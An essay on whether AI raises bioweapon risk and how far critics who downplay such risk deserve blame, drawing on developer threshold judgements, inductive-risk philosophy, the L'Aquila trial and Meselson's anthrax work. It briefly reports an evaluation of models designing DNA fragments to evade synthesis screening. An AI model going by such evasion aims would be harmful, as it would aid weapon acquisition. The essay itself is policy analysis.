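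In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. It took the same view of the model underlying Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and judged that this model had not reached the higher threshold (*System Card*, 1 September 2026). In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so judgements about the model's capabilities apply to both (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

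These judgements partly support each side. The developer, which has every opportunity to test its best public model, doesn't think the model can replace the experts needed for a new kind of weapon. That agrees with what Wilke says about the present. But the developer no longer offers the reassurance about known weapons that critics could take from its 2024 reports. A developer may treat a model as having reached a threshold only as a precaution, so the judgement about known weapons doesn't prove that a novice with Opus 5.5 would succeed.

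It is also uncertain how much warning the higher threshold would give. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews new models in detail, agreed with the judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that the tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. MCNAIR's review found that the Mythos 5.1 decision depended on evaluations that require a lot of human work. Human studies are slow, and the newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from May, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1.

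### Which of the critics' claims still stand

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Claim | Most relevant evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses no immediate risk | Peppin and colleagues' review (2024); the companies' changed assessments (2025) | Weakened: developers can no longer rule out significant help with known weapons |
| Models lack practical know-how | Virology Capabilities Test (2025) | Weakened for written advice; the test does not cover manual skill |
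| Novices gain little in the laboratory | Hong and colleagues' trial (2026) | Stands for mid-2025 models, though a moderate benefit is possible; untested for current ones |
| Trained people gain little | Planning exercises (2024 and 2026); Anthropic's misuse cases (2026) | Weakened for planning; untested in the laboratory |
| AI cannot design a working virus | King and colleagues' phages (2025) | Refuted |
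| AI cannot design a virus that is both very lethal and very contagious | The trade-off in natural viruses; Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.2 (2026) | Stands for now, on indirect evidence |
| Making a weapon takes many steps beyond design | Past weapons programmes | Stands, but AI's effect on most of these steps is untested |

The last row reflects Ouagrham-Gormley's complaint that assessments of AI stop too early. Jasper Götting of SecureBio likewise told Transformer that people understand the operational side of an attack less well than the laboratory work. One of the few tests of a nearby step asked models to design DNA fragments that would get past a supplier's screening and still fit together. In Anthropic's February 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6, no model could reliably do both. But AI agents are already good at some kinds of logistics, and few people have examined the later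 steps that some critics rely on.

Some critics would add that nobody has used AI to carry out a mass-casualty attack, although hundreds of millions of people use it. This is true, and it is evidence against the most extreme fears. If AI had created a 50% yearly chance of a large epidemic, there would have been a one-in-four chance of two years passing without one.

The absence of an epidemic so far is almost no evidence for or against the risks that forecasters take seriously. Suppose someone considers two yearly risks equally likely: 0.3%, Williams and colleagues' baseline, and 1.5%, their figure for AI that matches top virologists. The chance of two years without an epidemic is 99.4% under the lower risk and 97.0% under the higher one, so two such years should raise the person's probability for the lower figure only from 50% to 50.6%. At a constant yearly risk of 1.5%, the chance of having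 had no epidemic would fall to one in twenty only after about 200 years.

An attack might also take much longer to prepare than the time since models passed the virology test. And a failed attempt may leave no record. In 1993 the sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, and investigators didn't learn what the sect had released until years later.

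The lack of attacks could also have more than one cause. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 new doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and almost none of their holders attack anyone, which suggests that motive is rarer than skill. If so, AI may change little by spreading the skill more widely. But AI companies have been filtering biology questions since 2025, and the filters may have stopped someone. A critic who takes the lack of attacks as proof that the filters are unnecessary would have to show that no attacks would have happened without the filters.

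## What a critic owes if the reassurance proves wrong

A critic can read the evidence carefully and still be wrong about the next ten years. In October 2026 Jason Kaelber blamed dismissive biologists for making people complacent, naming David Bellamy and Claus Wilke. Kaelber grants that both are AI experts with experience designing synthetic viruses, but he objects to what their readers may now fail to do.

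Kaelber, a structural virologist at Rutgers University, also rejects the opposite view, that AI will invent a virus deadly enough to end civilization. He worries about people using AI to make an existing virus infect humans, escape current drugs or cause different symptoms. As an example of how far such work has come, he describes a small biotech company that used AI to redesign the protein coat of a harmless virus. In mice, the new coat carried DNA into 94% of the brain's neurons. The method could help treat conditions such as Huntington's disease, but Kaelber compares it to changing which organ another virus attacks.

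He expects AI to modify known viruses rather than invent new ones, so he wants governments to prepare mainly for pandemics of known viruses and add a few measures aimed at AI. He fears that nobody will do this if the two extremes drown out everyone else. *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber and Wiley, 2026) also discusses his view that much of the safety debate focuses on the wrong targets.

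A middle position can be falsely reassuring too. If AI does become able to invent a wholly new virus, people who relied on Kaelber may have prepared for the wrong threat, so he is subject to any standard he applies to Wilke.

### How much evidence a reassurance needs

Inductive risk is the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but the best-known argument about it comes from Richard Rudner's earlier paper, *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner argued that because evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of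 belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make moral judgements as part of their scientific work, not only when they choose what to study.

Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that these judgements begin long before anyone accepts a hypothesis. Her example is research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer. One influential study used 50 female rats at each dose and found no significant rise in cancer at the lowest dose. A group of 50 is too small to reveal a one-percentage-point rise, which would matter a great deal among millions of people. Pathologists also had to decide which borderline growths to count as cancer. Countries that assumed a safe dose existed allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries, such as the United States, that did not.

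The laboratory trial of novices with chatbots involved a similar choice. People with AI did better at growing cells, but the difference narrowly missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance. A stricter cutoff gives fewer false alarms but more false reassurance, and only a larger or better experiment reduces both. A critic who writes that AI made no difference to that task has chosen to risk false reassurance, perhaps without noticing.

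Douglas says values should affect how much evidence a scientist asks for, but that doesn't allow anyone to treat a wish or a fear as evidence. "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" is still a bad argument. She also thinks the consequences of an error hardly matter if there is almost no chance of making one.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide how to act on it. A scientist who tests a batch of polio vaccine may not know whether it will be given to children or to pets, and a doctor treating children may want stronger evidence that it is safe than a vet would.

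Rudner had answered a version of this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has to accept that it is the right one, and the evidence for that is incomplete too. This matters for AI and biology because forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of a large epidemic can differ 200-fold or more, so anyone who publishes a single figure has made a disputable choice. Douglas adds that the public never hears about many of the choices scientists make, such as which growths to count, and so cannot weigh the consequences itself. People also act on what scientists tell them. In her 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, she argues that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent about harm they could foresee.

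Some philosophers still think Jeffrey was right about science itself, because deciding what to believe is different from deciding what to do. But publishing an essay is an action that affects other people, so this defence doesn't cover public argument.

Jeffrey's advice is still useful to critics. When Wilke tells readers not to worry about an attack that kills millions, he combines an estimate of the danger with a judgement about how much is tolerable. Under the decision rule for precaution, even a very small probability can justify a measure if the possible loss is large enough. He could therefore be right that the attack is very unlikely but wrong that nobody needs to worry. If he gave even a rough probability, readers could judge for themselves whether to worry.

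Public argument also reaches many kinds of people at once, and they would lose different things if a claim were false. The philosopher Stephen John discussed this problem in a 2015 article on research into neonicotinoids, pesticides that may harm bees. A scientist advising one ministry can find out which errors it most wants to avoid and adjust the standard of evidence to suit it, but can't do this for everyone in a public audience. John therefore thinks scientists should assert in public only what meets a fixed, high standard, so that people with very different values can all rely on it.

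By that standard, critics and the people who warn about AI-enabled weapons could rarely tell the public whether the weapons are a danger. Both could still say that nobody has shown it either way, but many listeners hear "nobody has shown that this is dangerous" as "this is safe". John's rule protects the public from overconfident claims, but it also favours inaction if governments do nothing until scientists reach a high standard of proof. A critic who follows it should say plainly that a lack of proof is no reason to relax.

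### Three questions about a failed reassurance

Whether a critic deserves blame for a reassurance that seems to have failed depends on three things: whether the claim was false, whether it was unreasonable on the evidence available at the time, and whether it changed what anyone did.

It can be hard even to tell whether a reassurance was false. If a critic says the risk of an epidemic is 0.3% a year and one happens the next year, the estimate may still have been right, though a critic who said an epidemic could not happen would have been wrong.

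Judging what was reasonable is harder still once people know how things turned out. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them an outcome. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than people who weren't told it did, and thought they would have seen it coming. After an epidemic, people will tend to see earlier warnings as obviously right and reassurances as careless. A fair judge has to consider what the critic could have known when writing.

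The effect of a claim depends on who makes it. Suppose a critic argues against a safety measure, and let d be the chance that the argument causes a government to drop it. Dropping the measure saves its cost, C, but gives up its protection, which is p × e × L in the decision rule. The expected harm from making the argument is then:

d × (p × e × L − C)

If a measure costs more than its protection is worth, a critic who helps get it dropped does good. The critic's authority doesn't determine whether the criticism does good or harm, because a greater chance of getting the measure dropped increases the expected benefit and the expected harm in the same proportion. But it does determine how much depends on the critic being right. In one of the scenarios that Williams and colleagues put to experts, a package of safeguards would avert 850 expected deaths a year. Leaving aside the package's cost,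 a blogger with a one-in-100,000 chance of getting it dropped puts 0.0085 expected lives a year at risk. A presidential adviser with a one-in-ten chance puts 85 at risk, and so ought to check the argument far more thoroughly before making it.

The extension of Huysmans's dilemma to reassurance needs a limit, because although all public talk about danger may have some effect, most of it has very little. Kaelber's charge is therefore more serious against Wilke, whose expertise gives people a reason to believe him, than against someone who repeats Wilke's conclusion to friends.

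A critic can also be careless without doing harm. Someone who publishes a baseless reassurance that nobody reads is at fault but lucky, like a drunk driver who gets home safely. Conversely, a careful critic can help cause harm without doing anything wrong, by persuading a government to drop a measure against an improbable disaster that then occurs.

The same questions apply to people who raise alarms. The claims about Iraq's weapons were false. Treating a 1% chance as a certainty was unreasonable even before the invasion, and the people who reasoned that way had the power to start a war. Noah Smith had far less power when he gave AI-enabled bioterrorism a 10% chance of bringing down civilization. Nobody can yet say whether his estimate is too high, but people can ask what he based it on. If it led a government to shut down useful medical research for no good reason, he would share responsibility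 for the cures patients didn't get.

### The earthquake at L'Aquila

The best-known attempt to punish experts for false reassurance followed an earthquake in Italy. Small tremors shook the city of L'Aquila for months in early 2009, and a local technician alarmed residents by predicting a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas. On 31 March, members of the national Major Risks Commission met there to assess the danger. On 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

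Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, attended the meeting. In a television interview recorded shortly before it, he said scientists had told him there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed when the reporter suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine. Prosecutors said this reassurance persuaded residents to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*. Many local families traditionally went outside after a tremor. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon whose wife and daughter died in the earthquake, told *Nature* that his family had discussed going outside that night but stayed in because of the official assurances.

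In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Mackinnon (2014) says the court found them guilty of negligently playing down the risk, but his report on the appeal opens, as many reports did, by saying they were punished for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. The judge, Marco Billi, thought their assessment was superficial and inadequate, according to Skeptical Inquirer's *Italian Court Acquits Six Convicted Seismologists* (2016). Physics World adds that he blamed them for their "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation" ordered by Guido Bertolaso, the head of civil protection. Investigators had recorded a phone call in which Bertolaso told a regional official that the experts would come to calm people down.

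An appeal court cleared the six scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. It acquitted him over 16 deaths but not over 13 others, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. On 20 November 2015 Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, rejected the prosecutors' appeals against the scientists' acquittal, according to INGV, the national institute of geophysics. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015) notes that the court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction. A court acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial in 2016.

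De Bernardinis's statement fails on all three questions. A series of small tremors raises the chance of a large earthquake, though that chance usually stays low, so "no danger" would have been wrong even if no large earthquake had followed. Small tremors also cannot release enough energy to prevent a large earthquake, because energy rises about 32-fold with each step in magnitude, so 100 tremors of magnitude 4 release less than 4% as much as one earthquake of magnitude 6.3. The statement also led some people to stay in bed when they would otherwise have gone outside.

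The scientists had been more careful. Enzo Boschi, who then ran INGV, said at the meeting that a major earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out. This was reasonable on the evidence, and the earthquake didn't show that it was false. But a different message had reached the public in the scientists' name. The earthquake came six days after the meeting, and a clear public correction in that time might have led some families to sleep outside. It is fair to criticize the scientists morally for not insisting on one, though their failure wasn't a crime.

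De Bernardinis also had an unusually direct effect on his audience. He was a government official answering the question that worried residents most, and they could act on his answer that night by sleeping in a car or a square. Wilke's readers can do very little on their own about an engineered virus. If his essay does harm, it will probably do so slowly, through budgets and laws that many other people also influence. Blame will then be harder to assign, because nobody will be able to name 13 people who died because of the essay, but the harm will be no smaller for that reason.

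### Matthew Meselson on anthrax and yellow rain

In the 1980s, the Harvard molecular biologist Matthew Meselson doubted two American accusations against the Soviet Union. He was right about one and wrong about the other. He was an unusually influential critic who had helped persuade President Nixon to renounce biological weapons in 1969 and had access to secret intelligence.

One accusation concerned an anthrax outbreak in April and May 1979 that killed at least 64 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies believed that spores had escaped from a military laboratory, which would suggest that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. American analysts quickly dismissed the meat explanation, according to the National Security Archive, but Meselson thought it was plausible when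 the CIA asked him for help in 1980.

Meselson explained why in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. According to textbooks, anthrax develops within five to seven days, but new cases had appeared for about six weeks. A cloud of spores would have blown away by then, while bad meat could have stayed in people's refrigerators. But a doctor who had been in the city and then emigrated to Israel thought the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson also noticed that four villages with sick animals lay in a straight line, though he supposed that a highway might account for it. He concluded that somebody would have to go to Sverdlovsk to find out.

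The Soviet government wouldn't let Meselson visit Sverdlovsk, so he met Soviet doctors in Moscow in 1986. Two years later, three Soviet medical officials presented their account to more than 200 American scientists and arms control specialists. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988), Meselson called that account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. He wanted more evidence, including interviews with survivors, but wrote that further Soviet openness might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt" that the outbreak was natural.

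Critics called Meselson a Soviet apologist. He told Statecraft that he had written down what the doctors told him and should have made clear that he didn't necessarily believe it. That is a little generous as a description of the article, in which he gave it as his own judgement that their story was plausible. A reader in 1988 would have had good reason to think he was leaning towards the Soviet side.

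In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, said that military work had caused the outbreak. Meselson led a team to the city that June and returned in 1993. His wife, the anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin, visited the victims' families and asked where each person had lived and worked. The team mapped these places and found that most lay in a narrow zone running south from the military laboratory. The villages where animals had died lay farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on only one day around the time of the outbreak. The team reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that the laboratory had released the spores into the air. The long series of cases had misled Meselson because inhaled spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease.

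The Soviet account was false, but Meselson's 1980 view of it was reasonable. He relied on the textbooks of the time and said that only a visit could settle the matter. The 1988 article is harder to defend. Its evidence came from officials whose government had strong reason to lie and had seized the doctors' records, and no outsider had been able to check their claims. The article doesn't seem to have changed American policy, since the Reagan administration had rejected the Soviet account throughout. It may have had more effect on scientists and arms control experts, who had good reason to trust Meselson and less access to secret evidence. In 1989 he also told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, no country had stockpiles of biological weapons, when the Soviet Union was running a vast secret weapons programme.

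The other accusation was that Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia were attacking people with a toxin called "yellow rain". Meselson and his colleagues showed that the yellow spots collected as evidence were the pollen-filled droppings of wild bees. Wade (1994), in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*, calls this a triumph of one man's science and says the government was never willing to admit the mistake. A few analysts still think attacks of some kind took place, but the bee droppings are not evidence of them.

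Wade thinks the two accusations together threatened to undo the treaty limits on biological warfare, so refuting a false one did real good. But being right about yellow rain was not evidence about anthrax. The 1988 newsletter that carried Meselson's article opened with an editorial that described the evidence for both accusations as largely discredited, though its editors had good grounds for saying this only about yellow rain. A critic who rightly exposes a series of exaggerated claims about AI could make a similar mistake by expecting the next one to be exaggerated too.

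### Noah Smith's change of mind

Smith himself once played down the danger from AI. In 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, he argued that large language models would not destroy the human race. He publicly changed his mind in 2026, some months before he wrote the essay that Wilke answered, and gave his reasons in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* in his newsletter, Noahpinion.

Smith says his mistake was to assume that language models could only talk to people. On that assumption, a model could destroy humanity only by persuading people to do it or by teaching them how, for instance by helping bioterrorists. He hadn't foreseen that models would write and run software with little human help. He now imagines a terrorist who uses AI to design 100 viruses and then to hack into automated laboratories and make them. He still thinks he was probably right about the models of early 2023 and remains less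 worried about robots exterminating people.

Smith's correction is mostly good. He names the earlier essay, identifies the assumption that failed and says which parts he still believes. He also admits that an earlier post was gloomier than usual because his pet rabbit was ill. He is perhaps too easy on himself when he says the necessary advances had not yet happened, since programmers had been using language models to write code since 2021. But he says he probably should have seen it coming.

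A change of mind isn't evidence that the new view is right. Smith says he isn't a biology expert and doesn't know whether his scenario is possible, and he planned to ask experts. He asked an AI model, which rated a catastrophic outbreak from a single compromised laboratory as unlikely but not negligible. By August he put the chance of civilization's collapse at 10%. Someone who was overconfident in one direction can easily become overconfident in the other, so Smith owes his readers the same care with the warning as with the reassurance.

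### What critics should do

Critics should say what a reassurance covers and how confident they are in it. Wilke does this fairly well. He limits his claim to attacks that kill millions and to the next few decades, and says he is "quite confident" of it. He is less careful when he calls designing a virus with AI virtually impossible, since researchers had already designed working viruses that infect bacteria. A critic should also say which users and AI models the claim covers. "AI doesn't help people make weapons" may already be false, but the narrower claim that mid-2025 chatbots gave novices little help in the laboratory will still be true in ten years.

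Critics should also say what would change their minds, preferably before it happens. This helps with the problem Fischhoff found, because readers can later compare events with what the critic wrote rather than with what seems obvious in hindsight. It also forces critics to check that their view depends on evidence. Ouagrham-Gormley might say how many stages of a weapons project a small team with AI would have to complete before she became worried. Smith could name a result that would lower his 10%, such as repeated trials in which the newest models gave novices no help.

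Proof that somebody had found a way around the trade-off between lethality and spread would refute Wilke, but responsible scientists might keep such a discovery secret because publishing it would be dangerous. He therefore can't take the absence of published proof as strong support for his view. He would have to name indirect signs that he was wrong, such as a developer's announcement that its model had crossed the threshold for new kinds of weapon.

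When critics turn out to be wrong, they should say so to the people who read the original claim. Meselson published the refutation of the Soviet account under his own name in *Science*, one of the most widely read scientific journals. A correction on an obscure website would have done less. Old essays also stay online, so a critic who made a claim about the models of 2024 could add a dated note when newer models make it unreliable. The L'Aquila case suggests that critics should also object when officials restate a careful claim carelessly. Peppin and colleagues can't stop a minister from citing their 2024 finding of no immediate risk in a debate about 2026 models, but they would have good reason to reply.

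The more influence a critic has, the more work these duties should require. It is reasonable to expect a scientist who testifies to Congress or writes for a large audience to state a probability and list the findings that would change it, though it would be absurd to expect this of someone chatting at a dinner party.

A critic could meet all these duties and still offer a false reassurance that leaves a country less prepared for an epidemic. But readers would have a chance to judge how far to rely on the reassurance and to notice when it is out of date.

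### Whether blame would silence useful critics

One objection to blaming critics for their mistakes is that they will stop speaking. After the L'Aquila convictions in 2012, the physicist Luciano Maiani resigned as head of the Major Risks Commission, and other members left too. He said that experts could not give the state calm, professional advice under such pressure. Experts who stay may protect themselves by warning too often. In January 2013, Italian officials told people in Garfagnana, Tuscany, that more tremors might follow a recent earthquake. Thousands spent the night outdoors, and no large earthquake came. The officials may have been right to issue the warning, but the convictions had given them a strong personal reason to do so.

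Experts are also more likely to be blamed for understating a danger than for exaggerating it. After a disaster, the public can find the expert who said not to worry. When a government wastes money on a threat that never appears, the loss is spread over millions of taxpayers, and nobody looks for the expert who warned of it. A scientist who cares about her reputation will therefore exaggerate a danger rather than understate it, even if both errors would do equal harm to the public.

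Suppose ten critics each argue that a different threat is exaggerated, and nine of them are right. If fear of blame silences all ten, the country avoids one false reassurance but has nobody to challenge nine false alarms. That could still be worthwhile if the tenth threat is an epidemic that kills millions and the nine false alarms do little harm. But nobody knows in advance which critic is wrong, and a country without critics is also less likely to spend its money on the right threat.

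The objection is a good reason not to blame people merely for being wrong, but a much weaker reason not to blame them for carelessness, because a critic can avoid carelessness without staying silent. Boschi had said that a major earthquake was unlikely but possible, and he could have repeated that in any court or newspaper. De Bernardinis could have avoided blame by saying the same thing, and residents would have been better informed.

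Criminal charges may sometimes be justified against an official who has a legal duty to inform the public and gives it baseless assurances, but they would be far too harsh for an essayist. For most critics, it is enough if readers and editors remember who was careless and who admitted mistakes, and trust them accordingly. People who warn of these threats should be treated the same way, or they will still have an incentive to exaggerate.

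Even this milder kind of blame can go too far if people attack a critic's loyalty or motives instead of the argument. Meselson's opponents called him an apologist for the Soviet government, which had deceived him. If those attacks had driven him out of the subject, he would not have gone to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and helped prove that his opponents were right about the source of the anthrax outbreak.
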